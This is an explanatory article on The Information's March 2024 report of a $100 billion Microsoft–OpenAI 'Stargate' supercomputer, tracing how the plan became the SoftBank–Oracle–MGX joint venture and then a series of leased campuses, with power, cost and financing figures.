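# The Information's March 2024 report of a $100 billion Microsoft–OpenAI "Stargate" supercomputer, and what became of the plan

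## What did The Information report in March 2024?

On 29 March 2024, The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had discussed building a supercomputer called Stargate in the United States for as much as $100 billion. Microsoft did not build the machine for OpenAI, and in January 2025 the name passed to a new company with SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX as its lead investors, as Scientific American reported.

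In early 2024 OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Freethink's *OpenAI and Microsoft are reportedly planning a $100B supercomputer*. In January 2023 it made another investment, which Quartz described as multi-year and multibillion-dollar. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI ran its work only in Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft would build any new supercomputer for it. OpenAI later negotiated terms that let it work with several partners, the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Wang wrote in September 2025.

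OpenAI needed supercomputers because developers train AI models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), wired together to work on one calculation. SiliconANGLE (2024) traced how Microsoft's machines for OpenAI had grown. In 2020 Microsoft disclosed a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, which the companies ranked among the world's five fastest supercomputers. By March 2023 it held tens of thousands of Nvidia's A100 chips, and the Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie said its cost was "probably larger" than several hundred million dollars. Stargate would have cost over a hundred times as much.

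### Power and capacity

Companies usually give the size of a very large data centre in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, because the electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run. Some figures cover only the computing equipment and others cover the whole building, so they are easy to misread.

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an August 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates how much power a data centre needs per AI chip. Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network roughly double that, to about 1,400 watts per chip. This is IT power, the electricity used by the computing equipment alone. Cooling and losses in power distribution add about a fifth, bringing total facility power to around 1,700 watts per chip. Engineers call the ratio of total facility power to IT power "power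 usage effectiveness", and Epoch AI took it to be about 1.2 for AI data centres and 1.5 for others. An AI data centre with 1 GW of IT power therefore needs a supply of about 1.2 GW.

Contracted capacity, which a customer has signed for whether or not it has been built, also differs from operating capacity, which is installed and in use. The gap can be large even in an established market. According to Epoch AI, Dominion, the main electricity company in Northern Virginia, had connected just over 4 GW of data centres since 2019 and held contracts for 5.8 GW. The gigawatts in the March 2024 story were a figure that executives had discussed, neither contracted nor operating.

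### The plan

Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati wrote the story for The Information. In its opening paragraphs, which are free to read, they reported that executives at Microsoft and OpenAI had been drawing up plans for a data centre project containing a supercomputer with "millions of specialized server chips". They wrote that the project could cost as much as $100 billion, about 100 times as much as some of the biggest data centres at the time, and that Microsoft would probably finance it. The Information described it as the largest of a series of installations that the companies hoped to build over six years. The rest of the article is for subscribers, so the phases, dates, power figure and engineering details reached the wider public through other outlets' summaries.

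According to the Reuters summary that NDTV carried, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft employees had divided the supercomputers into five phases, and the companies were midway through the third. Phase 4 was a smaller supercomputer for OpenAI, due around 2026. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, placed it in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Microsoft had recently won approval for a $1 billion expansion and bought another 1,000 acres. The site could grow to support a $10 billion machine. Phase 5 was Stargate, which the executives had talked of launching in 2028 at the earliest and expanding until 2030, when it might draw up to 5 GW, according to a sentence from the original report quoted in Epoch AI's notes.

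Five gigawatts was a very large amount of power for one customer. Freethink pointed out that Palo Verde in Arizona, then the largest nuclear power station in the United States, had a capacity of 3.9 GW. All American data centres had used 19 GW the previous year, according to Bisnow's *Microsoft And OpenAI May Build $100B Supercomputer Campus*, so Microsoft and OpenAI had considered other power sources, including nuclear. As circumstantial support, Data Center Dynamics noted that Microsoft had hired a director of nuclear technologies earlier in the year and had discussed bidding for a Pennsylvania data centre site, next to a nuclear plant, that Amazon bought.

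The reported quantities are roughly consistent. At 1,700 watts per chip, 5 GW would run about 2.9 million H100s. The $100 billion budget would buy a similar number of chips. Reuters, in *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024), reported that Nvidia's chief executive had just priced the company's next chip, the B200, at $30,000 to $40,000. At that price, the whole budget would buy 2.5 to 3.3 million chips, with nothing left for buildings, cooling or networks. So "millions" could hardly have meant more than two or three million, unless Microsoft used cheaper chips.

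According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly planning $100 billion datacenter project*, the designs put many more GPUs into each rack than Microsoft was used to. This density makes the chips work together more efficiently but concentrates their heat, which makes cooling harder. OpenAI also wanted to replace InfiniBand, Nvidia's proprietary system for linking servers, with the more widely used Ethernet. The summaries link this preference to Stargate, which may be misleading, because a follow-up newsletter by Gardizy in The Information linked it to the Wisconsin data centre, where plans were "more-concrete". That data centre was likely to use Nvidia's chips in many of its racks, but not Nvidia's networking cables.

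### How strong was the evidence?

The claim that the two companies were discussing such a machine had good support from the start. Three unnamed people who had taken part in the private conversations described it to The Information. Its reporters returned to the subject in January 2025, citing multiple people at both companies who had been involved in the talks, in an article that M.G. Siegler quoted at length in *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'*. Microsoft employees had called the project Mercury, while OpenAI called it "Stargate", after the 1994 film. The later article gave the target as "around 2030", which is compatible with a 2028 launch and two years of expansion but sounds less urgent. Because both articles came from the same newsroom, the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

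The $100 billion figure had less support. It came from one person who had spoken to Altman about the project and another who had seen some of Microsoft's initial cost estimates. Freethink counted both among the three people who described the plan, but the original wording is unclear on this. The second person is the better source, since Microsoft would be paying. Altman was reportedly trying to raise as much as $7 trillion for chip factories at the time, so a large figure from him is weak evidence of what Microsoft had agreed to spend. Both sources were describing an upper limit ("as much as") for a project that had no site.

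Stargate did not have a design either. Microsoft had not decided where in the country to put it, or whether it would be one building or "multiple datacenters in close proximity", a phrase Tom's Hardware quoted. The chips could come from Nvidia, AMD or Microsoft. Gardizy's newsletter repeated that nothing was final.

One source said that Microsoft's decision to go ahead would depend partly on whether OpenAI could substantially improve its AI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly plan to build a $100 billion AI supercomputer*. Most of the coverage left out this condition, but Gizmodo Australia stated it more strongly. It described the project as largely dependent on OpenAI's next major upgrade, due in early 2025, and recalled that OpenAI had failed to ship a model named Arrakis in 2023. Some OpenAI executives wanted more servers because they believed they could then use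 existing AI to generate training data for better models, so Microsoft, on this account, wanted to see progress before it paid for the computers that were supposed to produce it.

Neither company confirmed or denied the story. Frank Shaw, Microsoft's chief communications officer, told The Information, "We are always planning for the next generation of infrastructure innovations". The statement also referred to the frontier of AI capability, but it did not mention Stargate. Quartz printed a version that opened with a line about Microsoft's record of building AI infrastructure. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters and, according to Freethink, declined to comment.

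Some coverage also gave a second figure, $115 billion. Tom's Hardware reported it as the cost of Stargate, and Bisnow wrote of a "$115B artificial intelligence supercomputer campus". Data Center Dynamics and TechSpot applied it to all the upcoming projects together, and Reuters referred to "the proposed efforts", in the plural. The figure almost certainly covers all the projects. Stargate at $100 billion and Phase 4 at $10 billion come to $110 billion, which leaves a plausible remainder for other work, while a $115 billion Stargate would contradict the story's own headline. The total was more than three times what Microsoft had spent on servers, buildings and other equipment in the previous year. Bisnow also mistook the two years of expansion after launch for a construction time of up to two years.

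### What forecasters made of it

Within months, the plan was being used as evidence in arguments about how fast AI could grow. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the approach of artificial general intelligence. By March 2026 he was running a hedge fund built on its thesis, according to Fortune (2026). The chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and projects that the largest training cluster will grow about threefold every year. Aschenbrenner granted that this "may seem hard to believe" but listed four signs that it was happening: the rumoured $100 billion Microsoft–OpenAI cluster for 2028, Meta's purchase of 350,000 H100s, Amazon's nuclear-powered campus and a rumoured cluster in Kuwait.

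Set beside the trend it was meant to support, the 2024 plan looks small:

| Year | Largest cluster on Aschenbrenner's trend | The 2024 plan as reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Tens of billions of dollars, about 1 GW | Phase 4, up to $10 billion |
| 2028 | Hundreds of billions of dollars, about 10 GW | Phase 5 launches; up to $100 billion |
| 2030 | Over $1 trillion, about 100 GW | Phase 5 fully expanded, up to 5 GW |

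The report showed that executives were talking about sums that would have sounded absurd two years earlier. It did not support the last row, where the trend implies twenty times the power that Microsoft and OpenAI had discussed.

Epoch AI examined in August 2024 whether the computing used to train the largest models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and found the plan much closer to its own trend. Epoch AI and Aschenbrenner both forecast that the largest models in 2030 would be trained at roughly ten thousand times GPT-4's scale. Aschenbrenner assumed a larger cluster, with power use constant at 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent (computing power equal to that of one H100). Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power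 needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW. A 5 GW campus would then be enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations if the run lasted over 300 days.

Epoch AI used the March report to help set the top of its estimate that a single campus could reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030. It also cited the report as a sign that large companies were "indeed preparing" to spend on that scale, a stronger claim than The Information had made, given that nothing was final. The 5 GW figure had other support, such as the expected growth of data centres in Northern Virginia from 5 to 10 GW. But the most direct evidence about sites supported a lower figure. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility company, had said that sites for a 1 GW data centre existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be challenging. In later work with the research institute EPRI, Epoch AI projected from the growth of training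 runs that the largest single run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW.

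## Why did the Microsoft plan become a venture with SoftBank and Oracle?

Microsoft would not spend as much on OpenAI's computing, or build as fast, as OpenAI wanted. During 2024 OpenAI took over capacity that the software and cloud company Oracle was developing in Abilene, Texas, and looked for other investors. In January 2025 it used the name Stargate for a joint venture with Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. The partners planned a series of campuses instead of one giant site.

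### The talks with Microsoft

Journalists disagree about when Microsoft turned the project down. Cecilia Kang and Cade Metz of the New York Times, quoted in Siegler's *The $500B Phone Call*, give the earliest date. On their account, Altman was negotiating with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, over $100 billion of data centres in late 2023 when OpenAI's board unexpectedly fired Altman. He was back within five days, but Nadella was "spooked" and decided not to put up the money. Data Center Dynamics (DCD), in *Building OpenAI's Stargate* (2025), dated the collapse of the talks to 2024. According to a summary by CryptoRank, the Wall Street Journal reporter Jin (2025) also wrote, in *How Altman Tied Tech's Biggest Players to OpenAI*, that Altman asked Nadella for $100 billion in 2024 and Nadella refused. C.C. Wei, the head of the chipmaker TSMC, also turned Altman down, calling him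 "too aggressive for me to believe".

If Nadella had made up his mind in 2023, Microsoft, the expected financier, had already rejected the plan when The Information reported it in March 2024. An earlier New York Times story, *Microsoft and OpenAI's Close Partnership Shows Signs of Fraying* (October 2024), suggests a slower retreat. It cited four people familiar with the talks, who said that Nadella was at first willing to invest more but reconsidered after the firing, and that Microsoft "wouldn't budge" over the next few months as OpenAI kept asking for money and computing power. Most likely, Microsoft's leadership lost its enthusiasm in late 2023 while staff at both companies went on planning, and the talks gradually ended during 2024.

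DCD gave two reasons for the failure: Microsoft had become wary of spending so much on a growing rival in an unproven business, and OpenAI was frustrated by Microsoft's pace. The Information gave more detail in October 2025, in a report summarised in Deep News' *What Is Microsoft Thinking as OpenAI Backs Oracle?* (2025). Microsoft was already building for OpenAI in Wisconsin, where the site needed nearly 1 GW, and in Atlanta. Altman wanted gigawatts more, which would have cost Microsoft hundreds of billions of dollars. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, and her team repeatedly warned that meeting his demands could leave the company with data centres that never earned back their cost.

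The complaints about pace were more specific. Contractors in Wisconsin had poured concrete unevenly, which set the project back by several months. At a meeting in mid-2024, Altman asked Noelle Walsh, the Microsoft executive in charge of data centre construction, why the schedule could not be shorter, and suggested taking the matter to Nadella. Executives at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, privately believed that no cloud provider could build as fast as OpenAI was asking. The disputes over money and speed were partly the same, because building faster meant committing money before anyone knew whether OpenAI's revenue would cover it.

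### How OpenAI came to Abilene

OpenAI was not involved in the Abilene site at first. Lancium, a former cryptocurrency miner, owned the campus and leased it to Crusoe, another company that had moved from cryptocurrency into AI. Crusoe planned to build 200 MW of data centres there for Oracle, according to DCD, and Oracle was discussing the capacity with Elon Musk for his AI company, xAI. The xAI version was code-named Project Ludicrous, a reference to the film *Spaceballs*, according to a passage from The Information that Siegler quoted.

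Musk then decided to build his own data centre, in Memphis, and Altman "pounced", according to three people who worked on the deal. From June 2024, Oracle and Crusoe developed the site for OpenAI instead. Siegler's chronology dates xAI's withdrawal to July, but OpenAI and Oracle had announced their agreement in June, so the withdrawal probably became public in July.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft did not allow it to rent servers from Oracle. Microsoft agreed to an exception in June, which let OpenAI make a $10 billion deal, according to DeepLearning.AI's *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*. The exception worked by adding Microsoft to the chain of companies between the land and OpenAI:

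1. Lancium leased the site to Crusoe.
2. Crusoe would put up the buildings and lease them to Oracle.
3. Oracle would install the servers and rent them to Microsoft.
4. Microsoft would supply them to OpenAI as part of Azure.

Formally, OpenAI was still buying all its computing from Microsoft. Microsoft was not deeply involved, DCD reported in October 2024, citing The Information, but the arrangement let it keep calling itself OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The arrangement also added to Azure's revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly turns to Oracle*. Microsoft got these benefits without paying for the building, and OpenAI got servers that Microsoft would not build for it. DCD understands that the joint venture later removed Microsoft from the arrangement.

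The exclusivity was already weakening by then. According to Deep News, Altman asked Microsoft in the summer of 2024 for permission to talk to other cloud providers. American and European regulators were investigating the companies' relationship, and Nadella was sensitive to the accusation that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Hood's team and OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, agreed that Microsoft could either meet a new request for capacity or let OpenAI find another supplier. If this account is right, the "right of first refusal" that Microsoft announced the following January had already existed in some form for about six months.

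### Looking for servers and money

In October 2024, after OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors, Friar told employees that the company would play a larger part in finding its own data centres and chips. She had already told shareholders that Microsoft was moving too slowly. The Decoder reported that Altman was particularly worried that xAI would overtake OpenAI. According to Siegler, xAI built its Memphis cluster in 122 days, although reports differed on how complete it was.

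Microsoft aimed to provide OpenAI with about 300,000 of Nvidia's newest processors, the GB200, in Wisconsin and Atlanta by the end of 2025. OpenAI wanted even more and was negotiating to rent the whole Abilene site, which Oracle expected to reach just under 1 GW by mid-2026 and perhaps 2 GW later. DCD noted that OpenAI could also pursue the 5 GW Stargate without Microsoft if it could find the power and more than $100 billion.

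Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, promised the money. According to CryptoRank's summary of Jin's article, Altman proposed over breakfast at Son's estate near Tokyo that SoftBank finance a nationwide network of data centres for OpenAI, and Son agreed. Siegler, drawing on Kang and Metz, wrote that the Biden administration was uneasy about the foreign investment a project of this size would require, so the partners waited while Altman built up relations with Son and MGX.

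Another financial reason for OpenAI to leave Azure was the profit that cloud companies make on rented chips. The Next Platform's *OpenAI Declares Its Hardware Independence (Sort Of) With Stargate Project* estimated that a cluster of 16,000 H100s cost about $1.5 billion and could bring in $5.3 billion in rent over four years. That is about $9.45 an hour per chip even if none is ever idle, which looks high, but half that rent would still leave a large profit. The joint venture would only partly spare OpenAI this expense, because at Abilene it would still be renting from a cloud company, and Oracle and Crusoe both expected to make money.

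Microsoft approved a second round of negotiations with Oracle in December 2024, according to Deep News, and these led seven months later to an agreement for another 4.5 GW. Bloomberg's *Microsoft CFO's AI Spending Runs Up Against Tech Bubble Fears* (2026) reports that Hood, doubting Microsoft's own forecasts of demand, "stomped the brakes" on data centre spending in late 2024. This may explain why Microsoft was content to let Oracle take on the next commitment, though it came too late to explain why the original talks failed.

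### The announcement of 21 January 2025

Altman, Son and Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison announced the joint venture at the White House with President Trump, on the first full day of Trump's second term. OpenAI and SoftBank set out the terms in *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). The new company planned to invest $500 billion over four years in computing infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, and would "begin deploying $100 billion immediately". Its first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank had financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, with Son as chairman. Microsoft was not one of the first shareholders, but OpenAI and SoftBank named it as a technology partner, alongside Nvidia, Oracle, OpenAI and the chip designer Arm, and said that OpenAI would keep increasing its use of Azure.

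The plan was less settled than these figures suggest. The partners wrote that construction had begun in Texas but they were still evaluating other sites and finalising "definitive agreements". According to DCD, executives at Crusoe, which was building the only site under way, were as surprised as everyone else to learn that the project was going ahead.

In a statement the same day, Microsoft (2025) stressed that, until its contract ended in 2030, it would keep its rights to use OpenAI's technology, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and Azure's position as the only cloud through which developers could reach OpenAI's models. OpenAI also made a large new commitment to buy Azure services. But Microsoft gave up exclusivity on new computing capacity, GeekWire reported, in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the chance to supply new capacity before turning to anyone else.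 Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build capacity of its own, "primarily for research and training of models".

Meyer (2025), in *Elon Musk fumes as Trump's Stargate AI announcement elevates arch-rival Sam Altman*, inferred that Microsoft had been offered Stargate under these terms and had declined. The new terms suited Microsoft well enough. According to a Bloomberg article carried by Business Standard, it kept its revenue share and its access to OpenAI's models, including those trained in data centres that SoftBank or Oracle paid for, and shifted some of the spending onto rivals. When CNBC asked Nadella about the venture, he replied, "I'm good for my $80 billion", referring to Microsoft's own planned investment that year.

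Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in October 2025, after nine months, as part of a wider settlement with OpenAI. OpenAI said it had contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services under the settlement. A further amendment in 2026 left Microsoft as what it called OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", with OpenAI's products normally appearing first on Azure.

### What politics contributed

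Construction of the first buildings at Abilene began in June 2024, five months before the election, so the chronology does not support Altman's statement to Trump at the White House, "We wouldn't be able to do this without you". Kang and Metz, in *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump*, reported that the venture had been in preparation for months and that the partners timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit for it.

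OpenAI had been courting Trump since the spring of 2024 as part of its outreach to both parties, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. In June its executives met him in a Las Vegas hotel, showed him Sora, the company's unreleased video generator, and argued for sweeping aside local regulations and environmental reviews to beat China. Ellison, who had known Trump for years, vouched for Altman. A few days before the inauguration, Altman spoke to Trump by telephone for 25 minutes and told him that the partners had completed a $100 billion deal, a stronger claim than the partners made in their own announcement.

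The new administration could still help in practical ways. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump had promised to use emergency declarations to speed up the privately funded project. On his first day in office, he also ordered faster permits for energy projects. Biden had already ordered federal agencies to identify public land for AI data centres, as Meyer pointed out, so some of this help would probably have come under either party. The clearest difference may have been over foreign money, if the Biden administration's doubts had held the partners back.

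Altman also needed protection from Musk, who was suing OpenAI and had become one of Trump's closest allies. The Information named the lawsuit and the shortage of servers as Altman's two main problems at the end of 2024, and said the Stargate deal could solve both. Musk attacked the venture as soon as it was announced, claiming the investors did not have the money. Trump dismissed the criticism, saying Musk hated one of the people in the deal.

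### From one site to many

The 2024 plan was for a single supercomputer of up to 5 GW. By early 2025 OpenAI was looking for sites in 16 states and considering as many as ten projects in the United States. Keith Heyde, OpenAI's director of physical infrastructure, gave DCD an engineering reason for spreading out, saying that the "sweet spot for a training site is between 1GW and 2GW".

The limit comes from the network inside the data centre. Chips training one model must constantly exchange results, and they lose time when they wait for one another. A bigger site needs longer cables between its furthest racks. Above 2 GW, in Heyde's view, the distances become so long that some racks might as well be at another site. Stacking racks on several floors would bring them closer, which is why Microsoft built its Atlanta data centre on two storeys. But Heyde expected future racks to weigh 6,000 to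 7,000 pounds (about three tonnes), which makes tall buildings awkward to design.

Training one model at several sites had become easier. Heyde said that the limits on the distance between clusters had "somewhat relaxed" over the previous year, and that clusters across a whole country could now work together if their connections had enough bandwidth. Google had already trained its Gemini 1 Ultra model across multiple data centre clusters.

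This reasoning is plausible, but it may not be why OpenAI changed course. Heyde spoke after the joint venture had announced its plan for several campuses, and Altman had reportedly pitched a nationwide network to Son even earlier. Also, the 2 GW ceiling applies to a single training cluster, and a larger campus can hold several clusters or serve users. DCD reported that a Stargate site in New Mexico could grow to 4.5 GW.

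A single 5 GW site needed a backer that could commit $100 billion to one place, and Microsoft was the only candidate. Without Microsoft, OpenAI had to work with developers that already had land and power and could raise money for each site separately. This was also quicker than starting from scratch, and Heyde said that OpenAI was "okay with a little bit of cost inefficiency" if it could train models sooner. A growing share of OpenAI's computing also went to answering users' requests, which smaller sites can handle.

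Only the financial reasons explain the change of partners. Microsoft could have built OpenAI a set of 1 to 2 GW campuses, and it was already planning to connect its own new clusters over a long-distance network. OpenAI kept spreading its capacity across sites even after it had Abilene. In March 2026 it decided against expanding there and put the capacity elsewhere, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, and Microsoft took the extra buildings.

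## Who owns and pays for Stargate now?

No single company owns Stargate. OpenAI rents its data centres from other companies, chiefly Oracle and SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, and those companies raise most of the construction money from investors and lenders. The joint venture of January 2025 has not built any of these data centres.

### The money promised in January 2025

Soon after the White House announcement, Altman told colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each invest $19 billion in the joint venture, according to a report by The Information that DCD cited. Each would own 40%. DCD believed that Oracle and MGX were contributing $7 billion between them, while other accounts said $7 billion each. The four partners would therefore put in between $45 billion and $52 billion, about half of the $100 billion they had promised to deploy immediately and about a tenth of the $500 billion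 total. Other investors and lenders would have to supply the rest.

Musk claimed that the investors lacked the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman denied this, said that construction was already under way and invited Musk to visit. Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thought that both men were partly right, because SoftBank had nowhere near enough money for the cluster but the cluster was going up in Texas. They considered only the first phase certain, and it would use just part of the $100 billion.

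Altman's reply did not really answer Musk, because Crusoe and its backers were paying for the buildings at Abilene. Musk was probably right about SoftBank's cash in January 2025, but SoftBank was later able to raise very large sums. In February 2026 it agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI in one funding round, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). That money went to OpenAI itself, and nothing suggests that either company ever paid its $19 billion into the joint venture.

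### How the joint venture stalled

In March 2025 Ellison admitted to analysts that he had not yet signed any contracts, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. In mid-2025 Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, said that the partners had not yet formed the company. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI and SoftBank had clashed over terms, including where to build, and had cut their goal for the year to one small data centre, perhaps in Ohio. *Stargate Mysteries Multiply* (Jander, 2025) noted that almost as soon as the story appeared, OpenAI announced a large agreement with Oracle that did not involve SoftBank.

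The Information published the fullest account in February 2026, citing three people involved. According to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, they said the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres. Wallstreetcn's *A year after the White House press conference* (2026) reports that within weeks of the announcement, the partners were disagreeing about who was responsible for what. Some executives proposed making Stargate an independent company that would build data centres and lease them to OpenAI, perhaps taking some of OpenAI's employees with it. Executives also discussed using it to raise money for chips, but neither idea was carried out.

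OpenAI meanwhile tried to build its own data centres. Its employees travelled the country looking for sites of 800 MW to 1.2 GW that could have power in 2026 or 2027, but the company could not find affordable financing. The Decoder wrote that lenders were unwilling to back a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. Wallstreetcn also reported the refusal, and added that borrowing would cost much less if a tenant with better credit, such as Oracle, signed the lease and sublet the capacity to OpenAI. Data-centre lenders rely on the tenant's rent for repayment, so a more creditworthy tenant lowers their risk. Within about two months OpenAI had paused its plans, and Oracle took over sites OpenAI had been considering, including one in Wisconsin.

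All three companies declined to comment on The Information's report, but OpenAI executives' statements elsewhere were consistent with it. At Davos in January 2026, Friar said that working with cloud partners was "a way to keep the balance sheet light", though she left open whether OpenAI would build for itself within three years. Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's infrastructure, described Stargate as an "umbrella brand", according to Netmart Updates' *Stargate's Rocky Path* (2026), a reposted blog article. According to the same article, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, conceded delays.

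### Separate deals with Oracle and SoftBank

OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) announced the first of the deals that replaced the joint venture. Oracle would develop 4.5 GW for OpenAI in addition to Abilene. DCD put the enlarged contract at $300 billion over five years. According to The Information, the two companies also agreed to share the cost of delays and overruns, as well as any savings. This is unusual for a tenant, and it means OpenAI carries some construction risk on buildings it will not own.

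The deal with SoftBank took longer. OpenAI wanted a 1 GW campus in Milam County, Texas, to be the first it built itself, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. They settled after a long meeting at SoftBank's headquarters in Tokyo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*. SB Energy would own the campus, and OpenAI would take a long lease and control the design, including the cooling, racks and cluster layout.

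In January 2026, OpenAI and SoftBank invested a combined $1 billion in SB Energy, and OpenAI signed a 1.2 GW lease (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants, or rights to buy SB Energy shares at a set price. Their value rose from $3.6 billion in January to $5.5 billion in June, according to w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. SB Energy accounts for the warrants as a discount on OpenAI's rent.

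In September 2025, between these two deals, the partners announced five new sites. They said these sites, Abilene and some projects by the cloud company CoreWeave brought Stargate to nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and over $400 billion of investment over three years. Oracle was responsible for three of the new sites and SoftBank for two. Oracle (2025) put the combined capacity of its three sites, Abilene and a nearby expansion at over 5.5 GW, and Converge Digest put SoftBank's two at about 1.5 GW. Those figures already total about 7 GW, so CoreWeave's share was either very small or hidden by rounding. Oracle's figure included 600 MW for the Abilene expansion, which OpenAI later decided against.

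By September 2025, "Stargate" referred to more than the joint venture. SoftBank Group's announcement that month, *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* (2025), called it "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform".

### Who bears the risk at Abilene

Abilene is an example of how money and risk are divided when OpenAI rents. The companies and most of the sums come from DCD's account. The risks in the last column are inferences from each company's type of contract, because the full terms are private.

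| Company | What it provides | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lancium | The land, which it leases to Crusoe | Losing its rent if Crusoe fails |
| Crusoe, with funds managed by Blue Owl and with Primary Digital Infrastructure | The buildings, using $15 billion of debt and equity | Delays, overruns, and the buildings' value when Oracle's lease ends |
| JPMorgan | Two loans totalling $9.6 billion, included in the $15 billion | Default by the borrowers |
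| Oracle | A 15-year lease on the buildings, and the servers | Owing rent, and holding ageing chips, if OpenAI stops paying |
| OpenAI | Payments to Oracle for computing | Owing money for capacity that does not earn its cost |

Oracle carries the most financial risk. It owes rent for 15 years, but its contract with OpenAI reportedly lasts five. It was also in talks to spend as much as $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors for the site, according to a Financial Times report that DCD cited. The chips will lose value much sooner than the buildings. If OpenAI left after five years, Oracle would need another customer for a very large data centre full of old hardware.

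The arrangement lets JPMorgan rely on Oracle's credit instead of OpenAI's, but Oracle's creditors then have to worry about whether OpenAI can pay. In November 2026 Oracle raised about $9.9 billion from shares and $10 billion from bonds, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*. The bonds pay between 7% and 8.65% interest, which is expensive for a large, established company. On 20 November Oracle said it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract. Its plan also depends on credit from suppliers and on customers who pay in advance or bring their own hardware, so OpenAI may bear some of the upfront cost. Oracle's statement doesn't address whether OpenAI can pay for the data centres.

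### The shift to leasing

In spring 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture in favour of large two-way deals and long leases, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. One person involved said that OpenAI had "sidelined first-party data centres", meaning those it would own. OpenAI called Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy". The Financial Times report agrees with what The Information had reported two months earlier, and OpenAI's description does little to contradict it. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, published at the end of April 2026, added that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve".

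OpenAI paused a project in Britain and dropped its plan to lease a Norwegian site directly, and Microsoft took over the Norwegian lease. A person familiar with Microsoft's decision told the Financial Times that some of OpenAI's partners felt "let down and misled". Another source preferred Microsoft as a tenant because it was "more creditworthy". OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation for the British pause, but Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that only OpenAI's financing environment had changed.

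Leasing spares OpenAI the cost of construction but commits it to years of payments. OpenAI raised its forecast of computing costs through 2030 from $450 billion to $665 billion, according to DIGITIMES. For now, investors cover much of the gap between its revenue and its spending, and several of them are also its suppliers. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion in investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. In November it was reportedly raising another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026).

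### The Ohio lease and Nvidia's guarantee

OpenAI's largest lease so far is for a campus called PORTS-Pike, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy will build, own and operate it, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. OpenAI (2026) announced the lease on 17 August 2026 and said it would start paying only as finished capacity became available.

The reported sizes differ because they measure different things:

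- **10 GW** is the new generating capacity that SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) also uses it as the size of the data centre.
- **8 GW** is the IT power that OpenAI is leasing. NVIDIA (2026) stated that the 10 GW of generation "results in" 8 GW for computing. The ratio of 1.25 is close to the 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for AI data centres.
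- **4.25 GW** is the part of the 8 GW that Nvidia has agreed to guarantee. It has an option to guarantee the other 3.75 GW.
- **800 MW** is the first capacity due to open, in 2028. Construction will continue until 2032.

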